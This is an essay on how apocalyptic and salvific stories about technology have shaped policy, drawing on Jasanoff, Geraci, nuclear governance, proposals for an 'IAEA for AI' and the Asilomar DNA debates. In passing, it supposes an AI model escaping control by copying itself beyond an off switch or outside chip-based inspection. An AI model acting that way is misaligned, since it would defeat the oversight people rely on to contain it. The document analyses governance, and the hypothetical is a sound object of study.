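# How stories of apocalypse and salvation have shaped AI safety research and regulation

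## What an imaginary is, and how to tell whether one has influenced policy

Writers, engineers and politicians have long described advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in language borrowed from religion and fiction. Apocalyptic descriptions present the technology as leading to an irreversible break in history, usually the end of humanity or of the present order. Salvific descriptions present it as freeing people from death, want or other basic limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, wrote in 2025 that artificial superintelligence "will be able to destroy us". *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes this statement as typical of MIRI's outlook. In 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised a future in which "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now",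 which *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) treats as an example of how company leaders write about AI.

It is hard to tell whether such images have changed which AI risks governments and funders act on and which they dismiss, because other influences were present too. Legislators who vote for an AI law have usually heard the stories, but they have also heard from companies, scientists, constituents and foreign governments. Nuclear energy, genetic engineering and space travel attracted similar images decades earlier, which gives some basis for comparison. Whether the feared or promised future is likely is a separate question, since a danger described in apocalyptic terms can still be real.

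A few terms recur in the dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and a system that pursues something else is misaligned. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and job loss.

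Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three camps in the debate over AI policy, using one manifesto for each. MIRI represents those who fear extinction and want international limits on development. The investor Marc Andreessen represents accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible because they judge its benefits greater than its risks. The Distributed AI Research Institute represents critics who focus on present harms and want communities to refuse harmful systems even when engineers can build them. The three texts show how differently the camps picture the future, but they cannot establish that any camp influenced government policy.

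### Jasanoff's definition

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology studies, and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term *sociotechnical imaginary* in 2009, in a study of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Jasanoff's 2015 definition, now in general use, describes imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". She adds that these visions draw on a shared idea of how people should live together, in a way that both depends on and supports advances in science and technology. In *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 articles that use the concept, Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne note that the 2009 version concerned nations, while the later one also covers companies, social movements and professional societies. The change matters for AI because companies and movements have produced many of the best-known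 visions of AI.

An imaginary must be *collectively held*. According to Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, one person's vision counts only if it comes to "take hold in other minds" and people start working to make it real. Altman's sentence therefore becomes part of an imaginary only when engineers, investors or ministries plan around it.

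The vision must also be *institutionally stabilized*, meaning that organisations build it into budgets, rules and routines so that it outlasts its first supporters' enthusiasm. A standard American example is *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report in which Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime research chief, called for a permanent public body to fund science. *Resources*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, credits the report with helping to make federally funded basic research central to American ideas of national power and progress. Many visions meet only some of the criteria. Hendriks and colleagues describe how technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air won over technical experts and some policymakers in Sweden but never found much response in the wider society. By Jasanoff's standard, such a vision is still only emerging. Biegon, Ølgaard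 and Watts (2026) stress in *Interrogating the imaginary turn* that the 2015 wording excludes many ideas about technological progress for this reason.

*Publicly performed* means that people act out the vision where others can see it, in speeches, exhibitions, laws or demonstrations. *The Compulsory Imaginary* treats the chief executive's essay as a model case. It interprets Altman's promise as a moral justification more than a forecast, because the promise presents whoever builds the technology as acting for humanity rather than for a firm. This is a plausible account of the purpose of such essays, but the essays alone can't show whether readers in government accept the justification.

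The last element, *desirable futures*, makes the concept a moral one. In *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, a research proposal that predates the 2009 article, Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling wrote that imaginaries describe futures people could attain and also prescribe the ones they ought to attain.

An imaginary can include fears of the end of the world, even though the definition refers to desirable futures, because hope and fear usually come together in practice. In a 2009 passage quoted in *Sociotechnical imaginaries of low-carbon waste-energy futures*, Jasanoff and Kim wrote that national policies weigh a desired future against the fear of failing to reach it and the fear of doing unintended harm on the way. The Harvard programme likewise finds that official texts in Western countries set the promise of science beside "negative imaginaries" of crisis, paralysis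 or falling behind other nations.

A movement can organise around something it dreads. *Hearts and minds* (Hughes 2024) follows the farmers, teachers, builders and shopkeepers who opposed fracking, the extraction of gas by fracturing rock, until the Irish legislature banned it in 2017. Fear of drilling brought them together, but they were also defending a picture of County Leitrim as a place of farming, fishing and sustainable local life. A prediction of apocalypse is only a warning unless it comes with a picture of the arrangement people want instead. MIRI offers both. It warns of extinction, and it wants a future in which governments jointly halt or strictly limit AI development and keep the means to switch it off.

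Not all scholars give fear this much weight. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* cites the view of Cave, Dihal and Dillon that negative visions of AI serve the dominant, positive one. *Sociotechnical imaginaries and public communication*, a framework for analysing how people talk about AI, leaves the matter open by recording a technology's predicted role separately from the speaker's judgement of it. This separation is useful because listeners can disagree about whether a prediction, such as machines doing most paid work, is a promise or a threat.

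### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, made the best-known argument that writing about AI follows a religious pattern. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: alienation within the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books, above all those by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

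*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) compares religious apocalypses with the writings of Moravec and Kurzweil. In texts such as the Book of Revelation and 4 Ezra, evil forces make good people suffer, and God will soon defeat them. In Moravec and Kurzweil, the source of suffering is the body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies after a few decades. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of death. The new kingdom becomes a virtual world of immensely intelligent machines. People receive software bodies instead of angelic ones by copying their minds into computers ("uploading"), and the same technique resurrects the dead as simulations. Kurzweil is also certain of the outcome, but where the ancient writers trusted God's plan, he trusts a "Law of Accelerating Returns", under which technology improves exponentially until machine intelligence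 surpasses human intelligence, a moment he calls the Singularity.

Most of what Geraci calls "Apocalyptic AI" is salvific in the sense given above, and predictions of extinction play little part in it. The books he studied promise rescue, just as ancient apocalypses end well for the faithful.

Two of the similarities, alienation and a better world to come, prove little, because nearly every programme of reform finds fault with the present and promises improvement. The promise of new bodies is a closer match, but not every author in the group makes it. Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep the bodies they have. Geraci's better argument is a comparison with Japan, where Buddhist and Shinto traditions allow that objects can share in the sacred, and where the public accepted robots without any story of escaping the body. One contrasting country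 is weak evidence, but it suggests that the Western story was not the only one available.

*Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) extends the claim to today's AI executives and commentators, and argues that they re-enact the habits of biblical prophets. According to the paper, none of them explicitly invokes the prophets, and the pattern works through a shared cultural memory that most people are unaware of. This may be so, but it makes the claim hard to test, because even if an executive denied having any such model in mind, that would not count against it.

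Geraci also claims that the religious pattern helped to win money and political attention. For evidence, he turns from the books to government. From 2001, the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce sponsored conferences at which many participants openly accepted the promise of uploading. One organiser, William Sims Bainbridge, directed a programme at the foundation and was a founding member of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group devoted to achieving uploading. Kurzweil spoke before Congress in support of nanotechnology funding, and concerns about cyborgs and hyperintelligent machines entered the text of the nanotechnology act that became law in December 2003. A congressional committee report of 2007 discussed the Singularity. Kurzweil's Singularity University, which taught from his books, opened at a NASA research park with money from Google and drew more than 1,200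 applicants for its first 40 places.

The strongest evidence is Bainbridge, who believed in the promise and held a post in a funding agency. The weakest is Geraci's claim that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology. Geraci reports the advocacy and then the increase without asking how much industrial competition or ordinary scientific lobbying contributed, and the spending was not on AI. He also concedes that Western robotics research for the most part "does not and cannot depend upon" these religious promises.

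### Four grades of evidence

Scholarship on imaginaries offers limited help with establishing causes. Biegon and colleagues, surveying work on war and security, find that scholars of imaginaries have largely neglected questions of method. The limitation is also partly deliberate. *Methodological Pointers*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, recommends studying documents, images, interviews and controversies, and explains that its comparative method does not necessarily look for causal connections that hold across cases. Jasanoff and colleagues note that political scientists, by contrast, compare countries to isolate the factor behind a difference. They hold that visions and policies shape each other as they form, so treating a vision as a separate force acting on policy misdescribes what happens. That may well be right if the aim is to understand what a policy means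 to the people who make it. But anyone who says that stories of doom moved research money or changed a law is making a causal claim and needs evidence of causation.

Evidence that an imaginary has influenced policy comes in four grades: resemblance between the two, use of the imaginary in the record, testimony by a decision-maker, and a policy change that rival explanations do not account for. To see how these differ, suppose a popular television drama features a computer that nobody can turn off, and eight months later a parliament passes a law requiring an emergency off switch in every large data centre.

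At first, the only evidence of influence is *resemblance*: the drama and the law both centre on an off switch. That is only a reason to look further, because engineers fitted emergency stops to factory machines long before anyone wrote the script, and the law's drafters may have copied a factory regulation.

Next, a researcher reads the debates and finds that the minister mentioned the drama twice and that a committee report named it in its opening paragraph. This evidence, called *use in the record*, proves that the people involved knew the story and thought it would persuade others, but not whether anyone voted differently as a result. Most of Geraci's political evidence is of this grade.

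*Testimony by a decision-maker* is stronger evidence. The committee's chair tells an interviewer that she had no interest in the subject until she watched the drama, and that she began drafting the next day. She is in a position to know, but she may misremember, or leave out less interesting causes such as negotiations with the electricity industry. The Irish fracking ban is a real example. Eugene Murphy, a member of the lower house, told his colleagues that "the real reason we are here" was that local campaigners had brought the matter to their attention. Hughes quotes this as a sign of the campaign's success, which it is, but politicians have a motive to praise organised voters, and Murphy was crediting the campaigners' work, not their picture of the future.

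The strongest grade is *a change that rival explanations do not account for*. Suppose the same parliament had rejected an identical bill a month before the broadcast. In the meantime, no accident occurred, no election changed the membership, and industry and campaign groups lobbied as before. A neighbouring country with similar data centres and politics never showed the drama, and its parliament rejected the same proposal twice. The drama would then be the best available explanation, though not a certain one, because two countries always differ in ways that a researcher has missed. Real policy seldom allows such a clean comparison, and researchers spend much of their effort finding out which rival explanations they can rule out from the surviving documents.

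### Reverse causation and the genetic fallacy

Reverse causation can produce the same evidence as real influence. Officials decide first, for other reasons, and then cite a story to justify the decision. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, allows for this when it describes imaginaries both as ends of policy and as "instruments of legitimation". In the invented case, the ministry might have settled on the off switch two years earlier, after a warning from insurers, and the minister might have cited the drama because it made a more interesting speech. The debates would contain the same references whether the drama had shaped the decision or only helped to justify it.

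The best way to check whether a story influenced a policy is to compare their dates. If drafts, budget lines or internal memoranda contained the policy before the story appeared, the story did not originate it, though it may have helped to get it passed. Private papers are better evidence than speeches, because officials have less need to persuade in them. The story and the policy may also have had a common source, such as a widely reported power failure that alarmed both scriptwriters and legislators.

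The other error is the genetic fallacy, judging a belief true or false by where it came from. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the idea because it resembled the creation story. The resemblance was real but had no bearing on whether the idea was true. Astronomers came to accept a hot, dense beginning because of measurements, including those of the faint radiation left over from it.

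People on different sides of the AI debate can make the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. Andreessen's manifesto, as Oldenburg and Papyshev describe it, links critics of technology with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, as if showing where a worry came from refuted it. Some critics of the AI industry argue that AGI research descends from eugenics. Even if they are right about the history, AGI could still be possible and its risks real. Geraci's parallel doesn't show that uploading will fail either, because that depends on facts about brains and computers. He says the promises matter for public debate whether or not they are plausible.

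The origin of a belief sometimes matters. If someone expects a machine apocalypse only because stories have always ended that way, pointing this out shows that the expectation is unsupported. It could still be true, and another person may have better reasons for holding it. Similarly, even if the television drama were proven to have caused the vote on off switches, engineers would still need to find out whether a switch can stop a program that has already copied itself to another building.

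## Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

South Korea bought its first power reactor from the American company Westinghouse, and its citizens later read about the same nuclear accidents as Americans did, but the two governments responded differently. Jasanoff and Kim's *Containing the Atom* (2009) attributes the difference to how each country had connected nuclear power with its idea of the nation. Because the technology and the accidents were similar, the study comes closer to a controlled comparison than most studies of imaginaries.

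### Containment in the United States, development in South Korea

American leaders presented the state as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control, and promised to contain it. Engineers put reactors inside thick concrete buildings. Congress also limited the industry's financial risk with a 1957 law that capped its liability for one accident at $560 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978. Jasanoff and Kim trace this approach to fear of the bomb, and argue that Americans linked reactors with the mushroom cloud even when nobody mentioned it.

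South Korean leaders imagined "atoms for development". In January 1947, the year before the Republic of Korea was founded, the newspaper *Donga-ilbo* was already running a column series called "Scientific Design for Reconstructing the Fatherland". President Syngman Rhee spoke at an exhibition on peaceful atomic energy in Seoul in 1956, though a year later he also asked the physicist Yoon Se-Won whether the country could build atomic bombs. In 1972, the military ruler Park Chung Hee put a new article in the constitution on promoting science and technology for the national economy.

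In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year and tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning. Local residents argued that restarting the undamaged reactor next door would harm their mental health, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission did not have to consider such harm, which left experts to decide which dangers to consider. Opponents had more success when they used the new safety rules. On Long Island, the county and state governments refused to take part in evacuation planning for the new Shoreham plant, and in 1989 its owner agreed to close it before it had operated commercially. After the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, American officials stressed that the Soviet reactor had lacked an American-style containment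 building.

South Korean newspapers also ran articles on the safety of the country's plants in the days after Three Mile Island, but construction continued, and the country went from one working power reactor in 1979 to nine by the end of 1989. In 1975 the industry's liability for an accident was capped at 3 billion won ($6.2 million), about a ninetieth of the American cap. When the safety of two planned reactors at Yŏnggwang became a political issue in 1988, two years after Chernobyl, the science ministry invited foreign experts to review the design. Jasanoff and Kim write that it did so to allay public anxiety. Protests in 1990 against a waste site on Anmyŏn Island led another ministry to set up a foundation to reassure the public about nuclear safety.

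Protesters could change where the government put nuclear waste, but they had less effect on the nuclear programme itself. From 2003, residents of the rural county of Buan fought a plan for a waste repository. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries*, which compares the accounts of nuclear experts, environmental activists and residents on both sides, concludes that the residents' visions of the future had little influence on national decisions. The government gave up on Buan and responded to local fear with what was in effect a local version of "atoms for development", offering the eventual host region $300 million, an annual fee of $8.5 million and the headquarters of the national nuclear company.

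Simpler explanations account for much of the contrast. South Korea has almost no oil or gas of its own, while the United States has plenty of oil, gas and coal. American utilities had also started to retreat from nuclear power before the accident, because costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected. They completed none of the reactors they ordered between 1975 and 1978. American money helped sustain construction in South Korea. The journalist Tim Shorrock, whom Jasanoff and Kim cite, argued in 1982 that the US Export-Import Bank had put $2.5 billion into Westinghouse's sales there and that the programme was saving the American nuclear industry. Park and Sovacool (2023), in *The contested politics of the Asian atom*, find that Japan, which also depends on imported fuel, has stayed as committed to nuclear power as South Korea, despite the 2011 disaster at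 Fukushima. Japan's history with the bomb is very different from South Korea's, so scarce fuel may matter more than national stories.

Dictatorship may also help explain South Korea's nuclear expansion, since South Koreans before 1987 had no county government that could block a plant and little freedom to protest. But expansion continued after the country became a democracy, which suggests that repression alone did not sustain it. Jasanoff and Kim mention in their notes that when South Korea agreed in the 1990s to supply its standard reactor design to North Korea, many activists who opposed or doubted nuclear power at home welcomed the plan, hoping it would ease tension and hardship in the North. This favours Jasanoff and Kim's own explanation, because the activists' support can be explained by a belief that reactors could help repair a divided nation, but not by fuel shortages in the South.

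The evidence for the American half of the argument is weaker. A 1989 study of the news media by William Gamson and Andre Modigliani found few images of mushroom clouds over a ten-year period that included Three Mile Island. Jasanoff and Kim call this misleading. They cite a 2008 Google image search that returned about 40,800 results, and the historian Spencer Weart's idea that the association between nuclear power and nuclear weapons works subconsciously. But a search in 2008 cannot show what newspaper readers saw in 1979, and a subconscious association is hard to test.

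The comparison therefore shows from the record that such stories were used in both countries. Jasanoff and Kim did not design it to rule out the rival explanations, and it does not. It also shows that the same accident can have different political effects in different countries. After Three Mile Island, American opponents of nuclear power had new rules to use against it, while the South Korean government had to reassure the public.

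### Atoms for Peace

Rhee's exhibition in Seoul took its name from an address that US President Dwight Eisenhower gave to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953) begins by describing the danger of nuclear weapons. The United States had carried out 42 test explosions, its stockpile had many times the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War, and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too. Eisenhower spoke of "the probability of civilization destroyed" and of humanity starting again from savagery.

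Eisenhower then turned to the promise of nuclear energy, in language close to a sermon. He wanted to lead people "out of the dark chamber of horrors into the light", and he ended with the hope that man's inventiveness would not be "dedicated to his death, but consecrated to his life". Experts would take the material used in weapons, "strip its military casing" and use it for medicine, farming and electricity in regions short of power. Yet he also warned that "salvation cannot be attained by one dramatic act", and his proposal was modest. Governments would deposit uranium and other fissile material, the kind that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, in a bank run by an international agency, which would lend it out for peaceful use. He recommended the plan partly because it could begin without a worldwide system of inspection, which the great powers were too suspicious of each other to accept.

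*Living in a Nuclear World* (Bensaude-Vincent, Boudia and Sato, 2022) argues that the nuclear order after 1945 depended on a sharp distinction between bombs, which people were supposed to fear, and energy, which they were supposed to welcome. Officials could maintain this distinction only by playing down the slow harm that radiation does in both cases. Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech did much to establish it. His warning about the bomb strengthened his promise of peaceful energy, because the worse the bomb appeared, the more valuable it became to put its material to peaceful use.

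An international conference approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and the agency opened in Vienna the following year. It had to spread nuclear technology and check that nobody used its help for weapons. These tasks conflict, since every country that learns to run a reactor gets somewhat closer to being able to make a bomb. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In the same year, Congress broke up the US Atomic Energy Commission, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The IAEA kept both tasks. Countries without nuclear weapons had little reason to let inspectors in unless they received technology in return, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made that exchange a general rule.

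The link between Eisenhower's speech and the agency is unusually well documented, because he was a decision-maker who described the institution, named it and saw it open. How much the imagery contributed is harder to say, because Eisenhower also gave a strategic reason that doesn't depend on religious language. He argued that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons had ended, that other countries would learn to build them in time, and that even a large lead in weapons could not prevent a surprise attack. A government that believed this had good grounds to offer other countries fuel and training in exchange for some say over how they were used.

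The outcome was also selective. Eisenhower's promise of peaceful energy led to an agency, research programmes and reactor exports. He had also told the assembly that his plan would begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's stockpiles, but this goal conflicted with American military plans, and very little came of it in those years. The American stockpile grew from over 1,000 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

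### Exceptionalism and control

Baldus and Ferl (2026), in *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, see this preference for managing a danger over removing it in current debates about nuclear weapons and military AI. They use discourse analysis to compare arguments about regulating the two technologies and look for shared visions of the future. Biegon and colleagues, in their survey of the field, describe the apocalyptic imaginary as the dark counterpart of a utopian one. Baldus and Ferl treat the two as parts of the same vision, in which a weapon is both a potential catastrophe and something a state needs to survive.

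Baldus and Ferl identify two such images, exceptionalism and control. Exceptionalism sets a technology apart from ordinary weapons and politics. Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article from the US Marine Corps University, is a clear example. It holds that AGI differs in kind from nuclear or chemical weapons and calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" so that the "Free World" can win the race to AGI and survive it. Control is the reassuring idea that suitable experts and procedures can manage such a technology. Baldus and Ferl argue that together the two images favour risk management and non-proliferation, and marginalise disarmament and preventive bans.

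The argument is persuasive about what the images allow people to say. If a weapon is uniquely terrible and also indispensable, the natural policy is to keep it, guard it and stop others from getting it. But states that own nuclear weapons have an interest in that policy and would probably prefer it whatever images people used. An analysis of discourse can show that people used the images, but it cannot separate the images' influence on policy from that of the states' interests.

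Campaigners for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017, also used apocalyptic language, basing their case on the humanitarian catastrophe that any nuclear war would cause. No state with nuclear weapons has joined. The same fear supported prohibition among countries without nuclear weapons and risk management among countries with them, which suggests that a country's conclusions depended more on its position in the nuclear order than on the imagery.

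### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an international authority for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The authority would inspect AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, spoke in favour of the idea a few weeks later. The proposal is one of many like it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found nuclear models especially common in plans that deal with global catastrophe and international security.

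These plans differ in what they copy. Altman and colleagues kept the inspectors but left out most of the promotion. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal that Hatz discusses, keeps Eisenhower's whole bargain. Member states would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from non-members. Others copy the earlier American plans of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the version put to the United Nations, the Baruch Plan, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a work Hatz reviews, expect rivals to reject, for the same reason, any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

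The analogy is weakest at the point where the IAEA is strongest, which is bookkeeping. At each plant, inspectors check a simple sum:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Inspectors compare the amount of plutonium a facility should have with the amount they measure. The difference should be close to zero, allowing for measurement error. If it is not, someone may have taken some, and the IAEA treats about 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. This method works because removing plutonium leaves less behind. But a trained AI model is a file of numbers that can be copied without changing the original, so inspectors cannot detect copying by checking whether any files are missing.

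For this reason, most such plans count chips instead. Training the largest models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. This makes chips the best counterpart to fissile material that anyone has proposed, but an imperfect one. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, whereas the same chip can train a dangerous model, recommend films or forecast the weather, and an inspector can't tell which by looking at it. Running a finished model also takes far less hardware than training it, so controlling chips does little once a copy has escaped. As methods improve, developers need fewer chips to reach a given level of ability, so each year they can train more capable models below any fixed threshold.

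Hatz lists further objections. AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is in a way that they did not about the hydrogen bomb. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), argues that comparing AI to a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where it fails. Finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is instructive, and the plans of 1946 show that governments once seriously discussed giving up their most powerful weapon. This is a fair reason to study nuclear history, but it does not justify copying the IAEA.

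The comparison between AI and nuclear technology has produced many proposals but less policy. Hatz notes that the European Union's AI Act, a binding law, draws on product safety rules. The American limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022, resemble non-proliferation, but officials justified them mainly by military competition. People have used the nuclear comparison to argue for both competition and cooperation. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes the US Department of Energy as announcing that "AI is the next Manhattan Project", which the United States would win. The columnist Thomas Friedman used the comparison to urge Washington and Beijing to regulate AI together, as they had once regulated nuclear weapons.

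### Whether fear made arms control possible

In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) defend apocalyptic warnings on practical grounds. They argue that societies build institutions against extreme dangers only once they recognise their scale, and that fear of nuclear catastrophe helped win public support for arms control. They draw on the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that people can identify the evils they must avoid more easily than the goods they hope for. On this view, calming fears of autonomous weapons would remove the pressure needed for negotiations.

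The Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war in October 1962. By the following August they had set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Governments had discussed a test ban for years without success, so the timing suggests that fear of nuclear war helped bring about the treaty. But the public was also reacting to radioactive fallout, which scientists had measured in milk and children's teeth, so its fear came from present harm as well as from an imagined end of the world. The treaty also suited both governments because it let them keep testing underground.

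The years just after the Second World War suggest that fear alone is not enough to bring about arms control. Hiroshima was recent, and leading politicians treated international control of atomic energy as a serious possibility, yet the Baruch Plan to establish it failed. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from limiting the number of nuclear states. Fear of war can also make a weapon harder to give up. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the atomic bomb to examine how an existentially dangerous technology becomes permanent, and attributes this partly to governments' belief that it protects them.

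For AI, the corresponding condition would be that the American and Chinese governments each believed an uncontrolled system could ruin them, no matter who built it. Kritski and Almeida report that American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026, and that both governments recognise the risks. Neither is willing to slow down, because each expects that the other would gain if it did.

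## Recombinant DNA, from Asilomar to the Cambridge hearings

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. They can then put the result into a bacterium, which copies it each time the cell divides.

The biologists developing the technique were the first to worry about it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with bacterial genes and put the product into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. Pollack later called the situation in such research a "pre-Hiroshima condition", comparing it to the atomic bomb several years before any politician compared it to Frankenstein. Donald Fredrickson,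 who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the controversy that followed, quotes the phrase in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

### The moratorium and the Asilomar meeting

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California told a scientific meeting about an enzyme that made splicing much easier, and someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself. The committee also asked the NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

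According to Grace's case study for MIRI, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), scientists everywhere kept to the moratorium even though no law backed it. The meeting was held from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists attended, along with 16 journalists and a few lawyers. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda.

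Fredrickson describes a quarrelsome meeting. When one panel proposed an elaborate set of restrictions, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked how many of its members had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the call for a moratorium but now wanted it to end. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, asked in an open letter for public participation in the decision, but the attendees never formally discussed it.

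On the third evening the lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained how courts might hold scientists liable for an accident, and suggested that the secretary of labor might get the final say over their research. One of the few non-scientists present later recalled, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), that his job was to warn of the penalties society would impose if "some Frankenstein bug" got out. He was writing forty years later, so the phrase may not date from 1975, but it fits the lawyers' talks, which dealt with how the public would react to an accident rather than with the biology. Fredrickson writes that the session made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. The next morning they approved the organisers' statement, with four or five votes against,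 and a day later a new NIH advisory committee adopted it as interim rules.

### Containment

The rules relied on physical containment, which kept organisms inside the laboratory, and biological containment, which used organisms that would die if they got out. The NIH guidelines of 1976 set levels for both, which the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes. For physical containment, P1 was ordinary good practice. P2 added a few precautions, such as avoiding airborne droplets, and P3 required negative air pressure to keep air from flowing out of the laboratory. P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving.

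The biological scale began at EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the strain genetically until only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required researchers to confirm the weakened bacteria's safety by feeding them to animals. The guidelines gave each type of experiment a level on both scales and prohibited the most dangerous experiments.

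The NIH could enforce its guidelines without a statute because it paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money. Before issuing them, it heard objections in public, including some from people who wanted more public representation. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that the NIH then published rules along the lines the scientific experts had recommended.

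### The Cambridge hearings

On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its first hearing on whether to allow recombinant DNA research at all. Harvard University wanted to build a special laboratory for it, and two weeks earlier a local weekly had put "BIOHAZARDS AT HARVARD" on its cover. Mayor Alfred Vellucci's press release announcing the hearing warned of "a creation that slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator". Time's *Doomsday* (1977) quotes his best-known sentence, "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein." The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reproduces the press release, along with a residents' committee's letter claiming that an accident could be worse than a nuclear explosion because death would be slow. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist, remembered that some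 opponents thought moving genes between species violated God's law.

In a recording of the hearing in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci tells Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning technical abbreviations, because most people in the room were not scientists. One protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!" On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at levels P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also set up a citizens' review board and later extended the moratorium.

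The members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a physician, a scholar of urban development and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company. None had done biological research, according to the local newspaper Cambridge Day. They met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury, listening to each side in turn. After 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and 25 hours of deliberation, they agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions.

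When the board reported, Vellucci asked for another 90 days of moratorium and the council gave him 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* in the Crimson. In February 1977 he proposed a complete ban and lost. He then voted for the board's recommendations, which made the decision unanimous. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* required institutions to train all laboratory staff, write a safety manual and submit it to a new city biohazards committee. Time called the standards "only slightly more strict" than the federal ones.

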